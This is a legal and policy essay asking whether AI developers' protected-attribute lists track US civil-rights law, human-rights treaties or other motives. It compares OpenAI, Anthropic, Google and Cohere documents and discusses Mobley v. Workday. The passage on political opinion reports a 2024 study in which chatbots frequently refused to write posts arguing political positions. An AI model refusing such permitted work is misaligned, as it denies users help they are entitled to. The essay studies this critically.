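# Do AI developers' lists of protected attributes follow legal risk or moral principle?

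## What do AI developers' lists of protected attributes say, and what is disputed about them?

Companies that build large AI models forbid people to use these models for hatred or discrimination. Some of their rules name personal characteristics, such as race, religion or disability, that must not be a basis for either. These characteristics are called protected attributes, and a developer's set of them is its attribute list. The lists are short, and why developers chose some attributes and left out others is an open question. One possible explanation is that they name the attributes that carry legal and reputational risk in the United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based. Others are that they chose attributes because of the harm that hatred does, the history of persecution or human-rights commitments, or that they borrowed competitors' wording.

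Two current lists are almost the same. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, offers other businesses a free program that flags harmful text. The program's reference page, *Moderations*, defines hate as content that promotes hatred based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. The *Usage Policy* of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, forbids users to engage in or promote discrimination based on race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste or disability. ConductAtlas, a website that archives companies' terms, gives 12 November 2026 as the date printed on the policy's current version.

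OpenAI's and Anthropic's lists each have eight attributes, and seven are the same. The eighth is nationality at OpenAI and national origin at Anthropic. Nationality ordinarily means citizenship, while national origin also covers the country a person's family came from, so abuse of Mexican Americans born in Texas fits national origin more easily. Both lists include caste, a hereditary rank found mainly in South Asian societies, although US federal law gives it little or no explicit protection. Both omit language, property and political opinion, which human-rights treaties include. The treaties also include "other status", which leaves their lists open to further grounds. Neither company's list includes gender identity, though a reader could fit it under gender. Age is also missing, and no listed attribute covers it.

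OpenAI's list determines which texts a machine labels as hateful, while Anthropic's limits what customers may do. Anthropic's list covers practices as well as words. A customer who used Claude to reject job applicants because of their caste would break the rule even if they wrote nothing abusive. Anthropic bans the promotion of "hateful behavior" in a separate clause that names no attributes.

### Three kinds of document

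Attribute lists appear in three kinds of document. The first is the usage policy, which contains the contract terms that restrict what customers may do with a developer's models. Anthropic applies its policy to everyone who submits inputs to its products, including people who use Claude through another company's app. The version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) for customers of its Irish subsidiary makes the policy part of the agreement with each user. If Anthropic suspects a breach, it may warn the user, slow or limit the service, or close the account. It may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

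OpenAI's contract terms, the *Usage policies* (2026), effective 20 November 2026, by contrast contain no attribute list. They ban threats, intimidation, harassment and violence, "including hate-based violence", without specifying what the hatred must be based on. Discrimination in hiring, housing or lending falls under broader rules, which bar customers from using the service to interfere with people's human rights and from automating high-stakes actions in those fields without human review. Customers cannot tell from these terms alone that OpenAI treats caste as a protected attribute. OpenAI's notice announcing the new version, *We're updating our Usage Policies* (2026), describes changes on model training, children, high-stakes uses and national security, but none on hatred or discrimination.

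A model-behaviour document describes how a developer wants its models to respond. OpenAI's is the Model Spec, which the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) presents as its formal framework for model behaviour. Anthropic calls its counterpart a constitution. According to *SpecEval* (2025), a study of how closely models adhere to their developers' specifications, Anthropic uses the principles in that document to train Claude. The rules in these documents apply to the model and affect customers only through what the model will or will not write.

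OpenAI's *Model Spec* (27 October 2025 edition) prohibits the assistant from producing hateful content against protected groups, a term it explains in brackets as "race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability, etc." All five named attributes are also in the classifier's list. Ethnicity, nationality and caste could be covered only by the "etc." OpenAI gives the rule "root" authority, its highest level, so neither business customers nor individual users can switch it off. It also acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully follow the document. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record updates on 18 December 2025 and 18 August 2026, chiefly about teenagers, false premises and the limits of the models' abilities, along with some small edits that the notes do not itemise.

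OpenAI attaches sample exchanges to its rules, and these show which traits are protected more clearly than the bracketed list does. In one, a user wants an advertisement for a roommate in Brooklyn with the line "No white people". The assistant should write the advertisement but leave out that line because it is discriminatory. In another, the user wants the same advertisement to exclude parents, and the assistant should comply. OpenAI treats a refusal as an error. In a third, a short, balding professor of computer science asks to be mocked, and the assistant should do so. OpenAI files that exchange under "non-protected characteristics". So the "etc." does not cover parenthood, and apparently not height, baldness or occupation either, though a user's request for jokes about themselves is weak evidence of how the assistant would treat jokes about somebody else.

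The content classifier is a separate model that reads a text or an image and returns a yes-or-no flag and a score for each of thirteen categories of harm. According to OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2 June 2026), its main purpose is to help developers protect their users and shield their applications. A business that runs the classifier decides for itself whether to block the text, send it to a human reviewer or let it through. The hate categories work on text only, so they do not cover a hateful picture without words.

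A classifier needs a firmer boundary than a contract does, because the people who prepare its training data must label each example as hateful or not. To train its model, for example, OpenAI wrote template sentences such as "[subject] is selfish" and filled the gap with either a demographic term, such as "Latino", or an object, such as "black blanket". It labelled sentences with a demographic term as hateful and those with an object as safe. OpenAI wanted to reduce the model's bias towards certain demographic terms, and it reports that 69,000 synthetic examples also raised an earlier version's score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when a program catches every hateful text and raises no false alarms. On OpenAI's own test set, the current model scores 0.790 for hate, 0.832 for harassment and 0.950 for sexual content.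 It recognises hate less reliably than sexual content, even with a closed list of eight attributes.

OpenAI classifies hateful content against groups its list leaves out, which it calls "non-protected groups (e.g., chess players)", as harassment, a category that covers harassing language towards any target. Abuse of old people or members of a political party can therefore still be flagged, but under a different label from hate. The label matters when a business sets a strict threshold for hate and a lenient one for harassment. Chess players are an easy example because nobody expects a civil-rights law for them, and the example doesn't explain why the elderly, the poor or refugees should be in the same category.

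One company's lists can differ largely because they serve these different functions. A contract can stay vague because the company keeps the power to interpret it. A language model can interpret "etc." because it has learnt from human writing which groups people usually mean. Annotators need a fixed definition to label thousands of sentences consistently. Companies also revise these documents on separate schedules, so one may change while another stays the same. Comparisons between developers should therefore use documents of the same kind. The near-identical lists at the start of this section don't meet that standard, because one comes from a classifier and the other from a contract.

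### The current wording

Google's *Safety and content filters*, which describes the filter for customers who build on its models, defines hate speech as negative or harmful comments that target "identity and/or protected attributes", without naming any. The table compares this wording with OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and includes two further lists that Anthropic uses for purposes other than discrimination.

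| Developer and document | Date | Attributes named | Open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content classifier | Documentation of 2 June 2026 | Race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status, caste | Closed |
| OpenAI, Model Spec, rule on hateful content | Edition of 27 October 2025 | Race, religion, gender, sexual orientation, disability | Open ("etc.") |
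| OpenAI, usage policy | Effective 20 November 2026 | None | No list |
| Anthropic, usage policy, ban on discrimination | 12 November 2026 | Race, ethnicity, religion, national origin, gender, sexual orientation, caste, disability | Open ("including") |
| Anthropic, usage policy, ban on exploiting individuals | 12 November 2026 | Age, disability, a specific social or economic situation | Open ("including") |
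| Anthropic, usage policy, ban on sorting people by biometric data | 12 November 2026 | Race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life, sexual orientation | Closed |
| Google, content filter | Current documentation | None | No list |

Anthropic's two extra lists include attributes that its discrimination clause omits. One forbids customers to exploit people through predatory loans or pyramid schemes on the basis of age or economic situation. The other forbids them to infer a person's political opinions or trade union membership from biometric data such as facial images. Because the policy names age, economic situation and political opinion in these lists, their absence from the discrimination clause is unlikely to be an oversight. ConductAtlas connects the policy with the EU's AI Act and data-protection law, among other legislation, but the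 site labels that summary as machine-generated and unread by any person, so the connection still needs to be checked. If Anthropic did take those clauses from European statutes, the two lists would follow the law closely, though not American law.

OpenAI's Model Spec contains a similar split. Under its fairness rule, the assistant should give no preference based on "demographic details or protected traits" when it helps someone decide, unless law or context requires it. OpenAI's example of an exception is an age restriction on a service, which makes sense only if age is among the demographic details the assistant should normally ignore. So the fairness rule covers age when a model grades an essay or ranks applicants, but the rule on hateful content does not name it.

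### Open-ended clauses

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each use an open-ended clause, meaning wording that extends a list beyond the attributes it names. Anthropic writes "protected attributes, including", and "including" ordinarily introduces examples. OpenAI's "etc." has the same effect. Google's definition is the broadest because "identity" could cover almost any group people feel they belong to.

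In 2023–24, the Future of Free Speech, a think tank that studies threats to free expression, found that every company in its study already used broad or open-ended hate-speech clauses. The wording in the table gives no reason to think this has changed. Among the general rules against hatred or discrimination there, only the classifier has a closed list, and that list is a technical definition that no customer has to obey.

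A critic concerned with free speech would call an open clause a defect, because users cannot tell in advance what the company will punish. A defender can reply that no drafter foresees every form of bigotry, and that a closed list encourages people to abuse whichever group it omits. Both would have to admit that the clause depends heavily on the word "protected", which Anthropic does not define in the policy. It may mean "protected by the law that applies to the user", in which case the clause covers every ground in local statutes and its reach varies from country to country. It may also mean "protected by this policy", which would make the clause circular, because the list of examples is the only guide to what the policy protects.

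Open wording also weakens any argument from what a list leaves out. If OpenAI's classifier omits age, then age is outside its definition of hate. But the attributes in Anthropic's discrimination clause are only examples, so the company may still act against a customer who discriminates against old people even if the clause omits age. The omission would show only that the drafters did not think age worth naming. Their choice of eight examples, including caste, is still informative, but as evidence of what they emphasized rather than of what the clause covers.

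### Six explanations

There are six possible explanations for why a developer lists these attributes. The legal explanation is that it names the attributes over which a plaintiff or regulator could bring a costly action against it. The reputational explanation is that it names those over which an offensive output would cause a scandal, drive customers away or draw political attack, whether or not anyone had broken a law. The harm explanation is that it names the attributes where hatred and discrimination injure people most. The persecution explanation is that it names those for which groups have suffered violence, segregation or exclusion in the past. The human-rights explanation is that it is trying to apply the non-discrimination principles in international treaties. The last explanation is that the drafters copied the list from a competitor, a social media platform or some other existing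 text.

Copying differs from the other explanations because it accounts for how a company got its list but not why the original list had those entries. A company could copy a list whose first author had consulted lawyers, and the copy would track legal risk even if nobody at the company had thought about it.

The companies' own statements of purpose cannot settle the question because they support nearly every explanation. At the start of the Model Spec, OpenAI says it aims to prevent serious harm and to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". A few paragraphs later, it calls human rights paramount to its mission and rules out the use of its models for persecution. This one document therefore gives some support to five of the six explanations. The admission about legal and reputational harm is stronger evidence than the other statements, since a company gains little by advertising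 a self-interested motive. But that aim applies to the whole document, and OpenAI does not connect it to the rule on hateful content or to any attribute in that rule. Anthropic describes its usage policy as a way to prevent real-world harm, but a company would presumably describe it that way whatever its lawyers had advised.

### Why only the marginal cases can decide

The lists' contents are better evidence than the developers' stated aims, but all six explanations predict most of the entries, so those entries favour none of them. For example, a developer worried about lawsuits or bad press would name race. Racial hatred also does grave harm and has a long history of persecution behind it, human-rights treaties forbid racial discrimination, and any list worth copying already includes race. The same is true of religion and of sex, which both OpenAI and Anthropic call gender.

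Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the point exact. For two rival explanations A and B,

odds of A against B afterwards = odds beforehand × P(observation | A) / P(observation | B)

where P(observation | A) is the probability of the observation if A is true. Let A be the history of persecution and B legal exposure. Either would lead a developer to name race almost for certain, so the fraction is close to 1 and the odds stay where they were. Caste is another matter. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a developer guided by persecution would name caste with a probability of 60 per cent and one guided by US legal exposure with a probability of 10 per cent. Finding caste on the list then multiplies the odds in favour of persecution by six. The true figures are a matter of judgement, and someone who thinks that caste litigation in the United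 States is a live threat will put the second one much higher.

Omissions, unusual inclusions and changes over time can all help show why a developer chose its list. Age is the clearest omission. US federal law protects older workers from employment discrimination, so a developer who simply worked through American statutes should have listed age, but neither OpenAI's classifier nor Anthropic's discrimination clause does. The omission of political opinion, language and property similarly counts against the human-rights explanation, because the treaties name all three. Caste is the leading example of an unusual inclusion on the current lists. Statutes, lawsuits and governments change from year to year, while a history of persecution does not, so a list that gained or lost an entry soon after such a change would point towards risk. Anthropic has revised its list before, so its revisions can be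 checked for this pattern.

Even the marginal cases are hard to interpret. Legislators often protect a group because others have persecuted it, so a legally protected attribute will usually also have a history of persecution. A close match between a list and a statute therefore does not show that the statute caused the list. The lists may also not be independent. If Anthropic took caste from OpenAI, or both took it from a third source, the two lists reflect a single decision to name caste, and counting them separately would exaggerate the evidence. Because a developer may have had several motives, a single entry can at most shift the balance of evidence between them.

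## Do the lists match US civil-rights statutes better than human-rights treaties?

If American legal risk explains the lists, they should resemble American civil-rights statutes more closely than human-rights treaties, and they do, by a small margin. Anthropic's list includes five of the seven grounds (characteristics on which the law forbids discrimination) in US federal employment law, and four to six of the nine in the main treaties, depending on how one counts caste. But four grounds appear in both bodies of law and Anthropic's list includes all four, so the difference comes from very few attributes.

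### The grounds in the treaties

The treaty list goes back to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly proclaimed in 1948. Article 2 gives everyone the same rights whatever their race, colour, sex, language or religion, their political and other opinions, their national or social origin, and their property or birth. It ends with the open-ended phrase "or other status".

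In 1966 the UN General Assembly adopted two treaties that turned the Declaration into obligations for the states that ratify them. The *International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights* covers areas such as work, health and education, and its Article 2(2) repeats the Declaration's list. The *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights*, or civil-rights Covenant, covers areas such as free speech and fair trials. Its Article 2(1) applies the same list to the rights in the Covenant itself, and Article 26 goes further by requiring states to outlaw discrimination on any such ground. If colour counts as part of race, the list has nine named grounds: race, sex, language, religion, political opinion, national origin, social origin, property and birth.

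The civil-rights Covenant also has shorter lists for particular purposes. In a public emergency, Article 4(1) lets governments suspend some rights, provided they do not discriminate solely on the ground of race, colour, sex, language, religion or social origin. That list omits political opinion, national origin, property and birth. Article 24(1), on the protection of children, leaves out political opinion and "other status". Article 20(2), which requires states to prohibit advocacy of hatred that amounts to incitement, covers only national, racial or religious hatred. The treaty's drafters evidently did not think every rule needed all nine grounds, so a developer's short list does not in itself depart from human-rights practice.

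### How UN bodies read "sex" and "other status"

Two expert committees interpret the Covenants, and *General Comment No. 20* (2009), from the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, is the fullest account of what the list means. A further ground qualifies as "other status" only if the unequal treatment lacks a reasonable and objective justification and the ground is comparable in nature to the named ones. The Committee adds that such grounds usually reflect the experience of vulnerable groups that have been marginalised and still are. This is close to the persecution explanation of developers' lists, except that it requires the mistreatment to be continuing.

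On this basis the Committee recognises disability, age, nationality, marital and family status, sexual orientation, gender identity, health, place of residence, and economic and social situation. It also reads the named grounds broadly, taking race and colour to include ethnic origin, social origin to mean inherited social status, and birth to include caste. A general comment interprets the treaty but does not amend it, so an attribute named only in the comment has weaker support than one named in the treaty.

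The civil-rights Covenant has a separate monitoring body, the UN Human Rights Committee, which dealt with sexual orientation differently. *Toonen v. Australia* (1994) concerned two sections of Tasmania's criminal code that criminalized sex between men, even between consenting adults in private. Nicholas Toonen, a gay-rights activist, complained that the sections encouraged harassment and discrimination, although the police had charged nobody under them for several years. Australia's federal government did not defend the laws, and it asked the Committee whether sexual orientation was an "other status".

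The Committee didn't answer that question and said only that "sex" in Articles 2(1) and 26 includes sexual orientation. It then found that the Tasmanian laws violated the right to privacy in conjunction with Article 2(1), and thought it unnecessary to decide whether they also violated Article 26. *Toonen* is therefore authority for a broad reading of "sex", but not for any particular reading of "other status". One member, Bertil Wennergren, justified the reading of "sex" on the ground that race, colour and sex have biological or genetic factors in common. That reason would not cover religion or political opinion, which are also on the list, so it can't be the principle behind the whole list.

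### The federal grounds

American employment law added its protected grounds through a series of statutes. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits job discrimination because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act of 1967 protects workers aged 40 or over. The Rehabilitation Act of 1973 and the Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 cover disability, and the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 covers genetic information, such as test results for inherited diseases. Together these statutes cover seven grounds, counting colour under race. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces most of this law, describes Title VII as a model for later civil-rights legislation in a report for the act's sixtieth anniversary (EEOC, 2025).

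Title VII does not mention sexual orientation or gender identity, but the Supreme Court held in *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020) that the statute's ban on sex discrimination covers both. The cases involved employees who were fired for being gay or transgender. The Court reasoned that an employer who fires a man for being attracted to men, but keeps an equally good female worker who is also attracted to men, fires him partly because of his sex. The same reasoning applies to an employer who fires a woman because she was identified as male at birth but keeps an otherwise identical woman who was identified as female. The dissenting justices objected that sex and sexual orientation are different concepts, and that nobody in 1964 would have understood the statute this way.

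The word "sex" has covered sexual orientation in the civil-rights Covenant since *Toonen* and in Title VII since *Bostock*, 26 years later. The EEOC's guide to the laws it enforces now explains "sex" as including pregnancy, sexual orientation and transgender status. Because both bodies of law cover sexual orientation, its inclusion on nearly every developer's list doesn't help show which one the drafters had in mind.

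These statutes bind only some employers. According to WorkSource's *Equal opportunity*, a Washington State government page, most employers come under the federal rules once they have 15 employees, or 20 in cases about age. Anthropic's clause has no such threshold. A shop with four employees that used Claude to screen out Muslim applicants would break Anthropic's rule but would ordinarily be too small for Title VII to cover. The count below therefore compares only the names of the grounds, not the scope of the rules.

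### The count

Coverage is the share of the grounds in a legal text that a developer's list also names. Calculating it requires deciding which words are equivalent. Here "gender" counts as sex, and ethnicity counts as part of race, as the UN committee treats it. "Nationality" might count as national origin, and caste might count as social origin and birth. The table marks these cases as arguable, and its totals show the range from excluding them to including them.

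Anthropic's list comes from the discrimination clause of its usage policy, and OpenAI's comes from its content classifier. The list for Cohere, a Canadian company, comes from *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI* (2024), for which Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama collected the policies of six chatbots on 8 January 2024. They found that only Anthropic and Cohere named categories in their rules on hate speech. Cohere may have changed its list since. The study groups everything to do with nations under one heading, so Cohere's entry for national origin is arguable too.

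| Ground | Federal employment law | Treaty wording | Anthropic usage policy | OpenAI classifier | Cohere, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sex | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Religion | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| National origin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Arguable | Arguable |
| Disability | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Age | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Genetic information | Yes | No | No | No | No |
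| Social origin | No | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Birth | No | Yes | Arguable | Arguable | No |
| Language | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Political opinion | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Property | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Federal coverage** | | | 5 of 7 | 4–5 of 7 | 5–6 of 7 |
| **Treaty coverage** | | | 4–6 of 9 | 3–6 of 9 | 3–4 of 9 |

Anthropic's federal coverage is 71 per cent. Its treaty coverage is 44 per cent, or 67 per cent if caste counts. With caste counted, the gap is 4 percentage points, which is less than one attribute, since a single attribute equals 14 points on the federal scale and 11 on the treaty scale. But the 67 per cent figure is generous, because "birth" also covers discrimination against people who are adopted or whose parents were not married, and Anthropic names neither group.

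The five attributes in OpenAI's Model Spec similarly cover four of the seven federal grounds and three of the nine treaty grounds. All these lists match the statutes better than the treaties, but the margin nearly disappears for Anthropic's list and OpenAI's classifier if caste is counted. Only Cohere's margin remains large under every coding of the doubtful entries.

Anthropic's margin narrows further if sexual orientation and gender identity are counted as separate grounds instead of as parts of sex. Anthropic then names six of the nine federal grounds (67 per cent). The treaty list has eleven grounds if the same two are added on the basis of the UN committees' readings, and Anthropic names seven of them (64 per cent) if caste counts.

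Race, sex, religion and national origin are in both the federal statutes and the treaties, so naming them adds four points to a developer's score on each scale. The remaining grounds are disability, age and genetic information on the federal scale, and social origin, birth, language, political opinion and property on the treaty scale. Anthropic names one of the three federal grounds and either none or two of the five treaty grounds, so its lead on the federal scale depends heavily on disability. But a drafter who consulted human-rights law as a whole would also have found disability, because the UN has a separate convention on the rights of persons with disabilities. The two Covenants date from 1966, before Congress had legislated on age or disability at work, so comparing their wording with everything Congress has passed since puts the treaties at a disadvantage.

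Employment law is a reasonable choice because many customers use language models to screen job applicants, but it is only one part of American civil-rights law. The housing and lending statutes have their own lists, and a count that used them would give different totals.

Even a much wider margin would show only resemblance, not its cause. Cohere, the only one of the three developers based outside the United States, has the highest federal coverage. It may have studied American law because it had American customers, followed Canadian law, or copied another company's list, and its score would be the same in each case. The count is most useful as evidence against the strong legal explanation that a company's lawyers simply copied the federal list into its policy, because none of the three lists includes genetic information, and Anthropic and OpenAI also omit age.

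### Counting in the other direction

Coverage does not count attributes that are on a developer's list but not in the legal text. Four of Anthropic's eight attributes (ethnicity, sexual orientation, caste and disability) are not in the treaties' wording, but the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights recognises all four. It places ethnicity under race, caste under birth, and disability and sexual orientation under "other status". The Committee also recognises everything on OpenAI's list, including nationality as an "other status". It recognises the three attributes that Cohere names and the others do not, which are age, gender identity and disease, and covers disease as part of health status.

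Three of the eight attributes on Anthropic's list, sexual orientation, ethnicity and caste, are missing from the wording of the federal employment statutes. The statutes still cover sexual orientation under *Bostock*, and ethnicity overlaps so much with race and national origin that its absence hardly matters. That leaves caste as the only attribute without a match in US law, so human-rights law covers more of Anthropic's list, eight attributes compared with seven.

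That perfect score is weak evidence that the developer consulted human-rights law, because the Committee recognises almost any attribute that a developer might plausibly choose. Between the treaty wording and its own additions, it recognises 18 grounds, counting sexual orientation and gender identity separately. Anthropic's list covers only eight of the 18, or 44 per cent, even with caste counted as both social origin and birth. The missing grounds include marital status, health and place of residence. A drafter who had worked through the general comment would probably have included more of them, unless the aim was brevity.

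Because OpenAI's classifier covers hatred rather than discrimination, the relevant treaty provision is Article 20(2) of the civil-rights Covenant, which covers national, racial and religious hatred. The classifier includes all three, if hatred based on nationality counts as national hatred, and adds gender, sexual orientation, disability and caste. By this standard its list is, if anything, too long. Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama make that criticism of Anthropic's and Cohere's January 2024 lists. They compare the lists with Article 20(2) and the UN convention against racial discrimination, and object that neither company explained why it went further. They cite a former UN special rapporteur on free expression, who suggested that companies explain in advance why their rules differ from international standards.

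Using Article 20(2) as the benchmark is open to question because it sets out only what states must prohibit. Article 19 allows further restrictions on speech if the law provides for them and they are necessary to protect, among other things, the rights of others, so a longer list can be compatible with the Covenant. But the criticism does show a problem with testing the lists against treaties, since a human-rights lawyer might fault a developer both for leaving political opinion out of a rule on discrimination and for including it in a rule on hatred.

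### The treaty grounds that developers omit

None of the three lists names political opinion, language or property, and Cohere's also has no equivalent of social origin or birth. The federal employment statutes lack all of these grounds too, which fits the legal explanation. But a developer with no concern for its own liability could also have reasons for each omission.

Political opinion is the most disputed case. A private employer who rejects an applicant for belonging to the wrong party breaks none of the federal statutes described above. A developer that listed political opinion would be promising more than those statutes require, and any user who thought a model had refused a request for political reasons could cite that promise in a complaint. The innocent explanation for leaving it out is that people must be free to attack political opinions, even harshly, and a model trained to protect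 those opinions might refuse to help them do so. Article 20(2) of the civil-rights Covenant also leaves out political hatred.

An experiment by Calvet-Bademunt and Mchangama gives this worry some support. In January 2024 they sent 28 requests to each of five chatbots whose answers they judged reliable enough to analyse. The requests covered subjects such as abortion, transgender athletes and the war between Israel and the Palestinians. When asked what arguments people make for a position, the chatbots complied 94 per cent of the time on average. When asked for a Facebook post arguing for the position, they complied 39 per cent of the time, and Claude wrote none of the 18 posts requested. The researchers sent each request only once, and they acknowledge that rules other than those on hate may have caused some refusals. Developers have also replaced these models since. Still, the chatbots were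 refusing to argue for political positions at a time when no developer's list named political opinion, and adding it could have made them more reluctant.

This explains why a rule on hatred might omit political opinion better than it explains why a rule on discrimination would. Dismissing a cleaner for her party membership is different from criticising her opinions. The UN committee gives the example of a food programme that helps only people who declare allegiance to a particular party, and banning that would still leave everyone free to attack the party. Religion is also a matter of belief, yet all three developers name it and presumably still want their models to discuss whether a doctrine is true. If they can separate an attack on believers from an argument about belief, they could do the same for politics. Anthropic's ban on inferring political opinions from biometric data suggests that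 the company knows those opinions can expose people to mistreatment. The legal explanation therefore accounts better for the omission from Anthropic's discrimination clause.

The omission of language is easier to explain without legal risk. The UN committee says discrimination based on language or regional accent is often closely linked to discrimination based on national or ethnic origin, so a drafter who had already listed ethnicity and national origin could reasonably think that language added little. Customers also have good reasons to distinguish between languages. A hospital may need a nurse who speaks Vietnamese, and a small firm may be able to offer support only in English. The committee accepts language requirements in employment and education if they are based on reasonable and objective criteria.

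The explanation could instead be risk from the developer's own products. If a model answers less well in Amharic than in English, its developer may not want to publish a rule against unequal treatment based on language. This is possible, but the rules in question restrict what customers do with a model and don't promise equal quality to every user, so the developer would have to fear embarrassment more than liability.

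Anthropic may have left out property for commercial reasons or out of common sense, and the two are hard to tell apart. The committee reads the ground as covering land, goods and income, or the lack of them. Anthropic's policy allows customers to use Claude in decisions on loans, insurance and rental applications, provided that a qualified person reviews the result and the applicant knows that AI played a part. A bank has to ask what a loan applicant earns, so a ban on discrimination by property would appear to forbid the ordinary business of customers whom Anthropic expects to serve.

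The treaty deals with this difficulty by allowing differential treatment that has a legitimate aim and proportionate means. A developer could write the same exception into its policy, but the rule would be longer and vaguer. The innocent explanation is weaker for rules about hatred, because legitimate decisions such as assessing a mortgage don't require abusing homeless people. The UN committee describes the stigma and negative stereotypes that poor and homeless people face, and a drafter concerned with harm would notice this sort of injury. Anthropic's rules against exploitation and bullying and OpenAI's harassment category give poor people some protection, but neither company names them in its general list.

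Social origin and birth are the easiest omissions to excuse, because the terms are unfamiliar outside human-rights law. A customer reading "birth" in a usage policy might not guess that it covers adopted children or the children of stateless parents. Cohere's 2024 list and the Model Spec's rule on hateful content don't mention social origin, birth or caste, but both lists are open and could extend to them. Legal risk is an equally simple explanation for leaving out social origin and birth, since no federal employment statute names either and a lawyer looking for likely claims would have had little reason to add them. It explains less well why Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's classifier leave out these general terms but name caste.

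## Which attributes actually expose an AI developer to lawsuits or scandal?

The legal explanation is that an attribute is on a developer's list because somebody could sue over it. This explanation is weak for rules on hatred, because hateful text seldom gives anyone grounds to sue in the United States. It is stronger for decisions about jobs, housing and credit, where federal law forbids discrimination and rejected applicants have begun to sue software companies as well as employers. A leading case, *Mobley v. Workday*, concerns race, sex, disability and age. OpenAI's classifier and Anthropic's discrimination clause include race, gender and disability, but not age.

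### Hateful text

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects most hateful speech from government punishment. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017) the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let the trademark office refuse names that disparage racial or other groups, and it recognised no general exception for hate speech. The government can punish threats and incitement to imminent violence, but those exceptions apply whichever group is the target.

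A developer usually has an even simpler defence, that the offended reader has no claim. Federal civil-rights statutes regulate how employers, landlords, lenders and certain other businesses treat people, and a racist essay that a chatbot writes for one user does not deny anyone a job or a flat. If the user keeps sending such essays to a colleague, that can amount to unlawful harassment at work, but the colleague's federal claim is against the employer. Defamation is a more serious risk for developers, because models sometimes produce false claims that living people committed crimes. But a defamation claim ordinarily requires a false statement about an identifiable person, which an insult to a whole race or religion is not.

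Courts have not settled whether a model's output counts as protected speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to rule that it does, at an early stage of a lawsuit against the chatbot company Character Technologies over a teenager's suicide.

Section 230 of the 1996 Communications Decency Act is also hard to apply to chatbots. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that others provide, so a social network is not ordinarily liable for what its members post. The immunity does not cover information that the company helped to create or develop. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which makes its developer look more like an author than a host, though the developer could argue that the user's prompt supplied the offensive idea. If that argument failed, the developer would lose the immunity, but the plaintiff would still have to show that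 the output broke a law.

Legal risk in the United States therefore gives OpenAI little reason to include any particular attribute in a hate classifier. Many other countries punish incitement to hatred, and a company with users worldwide has to consider their laws.

### Decisions about people

Most discrimination liability arises when an organisation decides how to treat someone, and the organisation is usually the defendant. If it used a model to decide, the developer's exposure depends on how much of the decision the developer took over. The table lists the main federal grounds in each field.

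| Field | Main federal grounds | Usual defendant | When the developer is exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Race, religion, sex, national origin, disability, age (40 and over), genetic information, military service | Employer | If employers delegate the selection of candidates to its product |
| Housing | Race, religion, sex, national origin, disability, families with children | Landlord, seller or agent | If its product screens tenants or writes advertisements |
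| Credit | Race, religion, sex, national origin, marital status, age, income from public assistance | Lender | If it takes part in the lending decision |
| Insurance | No single federal list; largely state law | Insurer | If its product sets prices or decides claims |
| Public accommodations | Race, religion, national origin, disability | Hotel, restaurant or other business open to the public | If its own service shuts people out |

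Public accommodations are the one field where a developer could be the obvious defendant, because it deals with customers directly rather than through an employer or landlord. A blind customer who cannot use a chatbot's website has a complaint against the company that runs it. Federal courts disagree about whether the disability statute covers businesses that exist only online. California's Unruh Act applies to businesses in the state, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have their headquarters. Its longer list of protected attributes includes genetic information, citizenship and primary language, none of which is in Anthropic's discrimination clause.

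Insurers routinely use some attributes that other laws protect. A life insurer charges a 70-year-old man more than a 30-year-old man, and the law generally allows it. A developer that sells to insurers therefore has a commercial reason to be careful about a flat rule against age discrimination.

### *Mobley v. Workday*

Workday sells human-resources software, including a platform that employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued the company in February 2023. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) sets out his allegation that he had applied for more than 100 jobs through the platform since 2017 and been rejected every time. He said he sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later. His CV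 listed his degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college, and his graduation year, 1995, so a program could have inferred his race and rough age.

Workday replied that it was a software vendor and that the federal statutes regulate employers and employment agencies. Judge Rita Lin dismissed Mobley's first complaint in January 2024 but let him amend it. In July she held that Workday was not an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. But she accepted his alternative theory, that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent.

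The agent theory rests on the wording of the statutes on race, age and disability, which define an employer to include "any agent" of an employer. Appeal courts elsewhere in the country had already held that a third party is itself liable when an employer delegates a traditional function, such as hiring, to it. Lin found that Mobley had plausibly alleged such a delegation, because Workday's tools recommended some candidates and rejected others instead of mechanically applying the employer's criteria. She found nothing in the statutes that distinguishes an automated agent from a human one.

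Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical case in which a vendor knowingly sells a tool that screens out everyone who attended a historically Black college, and the employers who buy it don't know it does this. The employers would not have intended to discriminate, so if the statutes did not cover the vendor, nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Workday cited an earlier ruling that individual supervisors are not personally liable as agents. Lin answered that the ruling protected people who had limited resources and whose employers already controlled them closely, and that Workday fit neither description.

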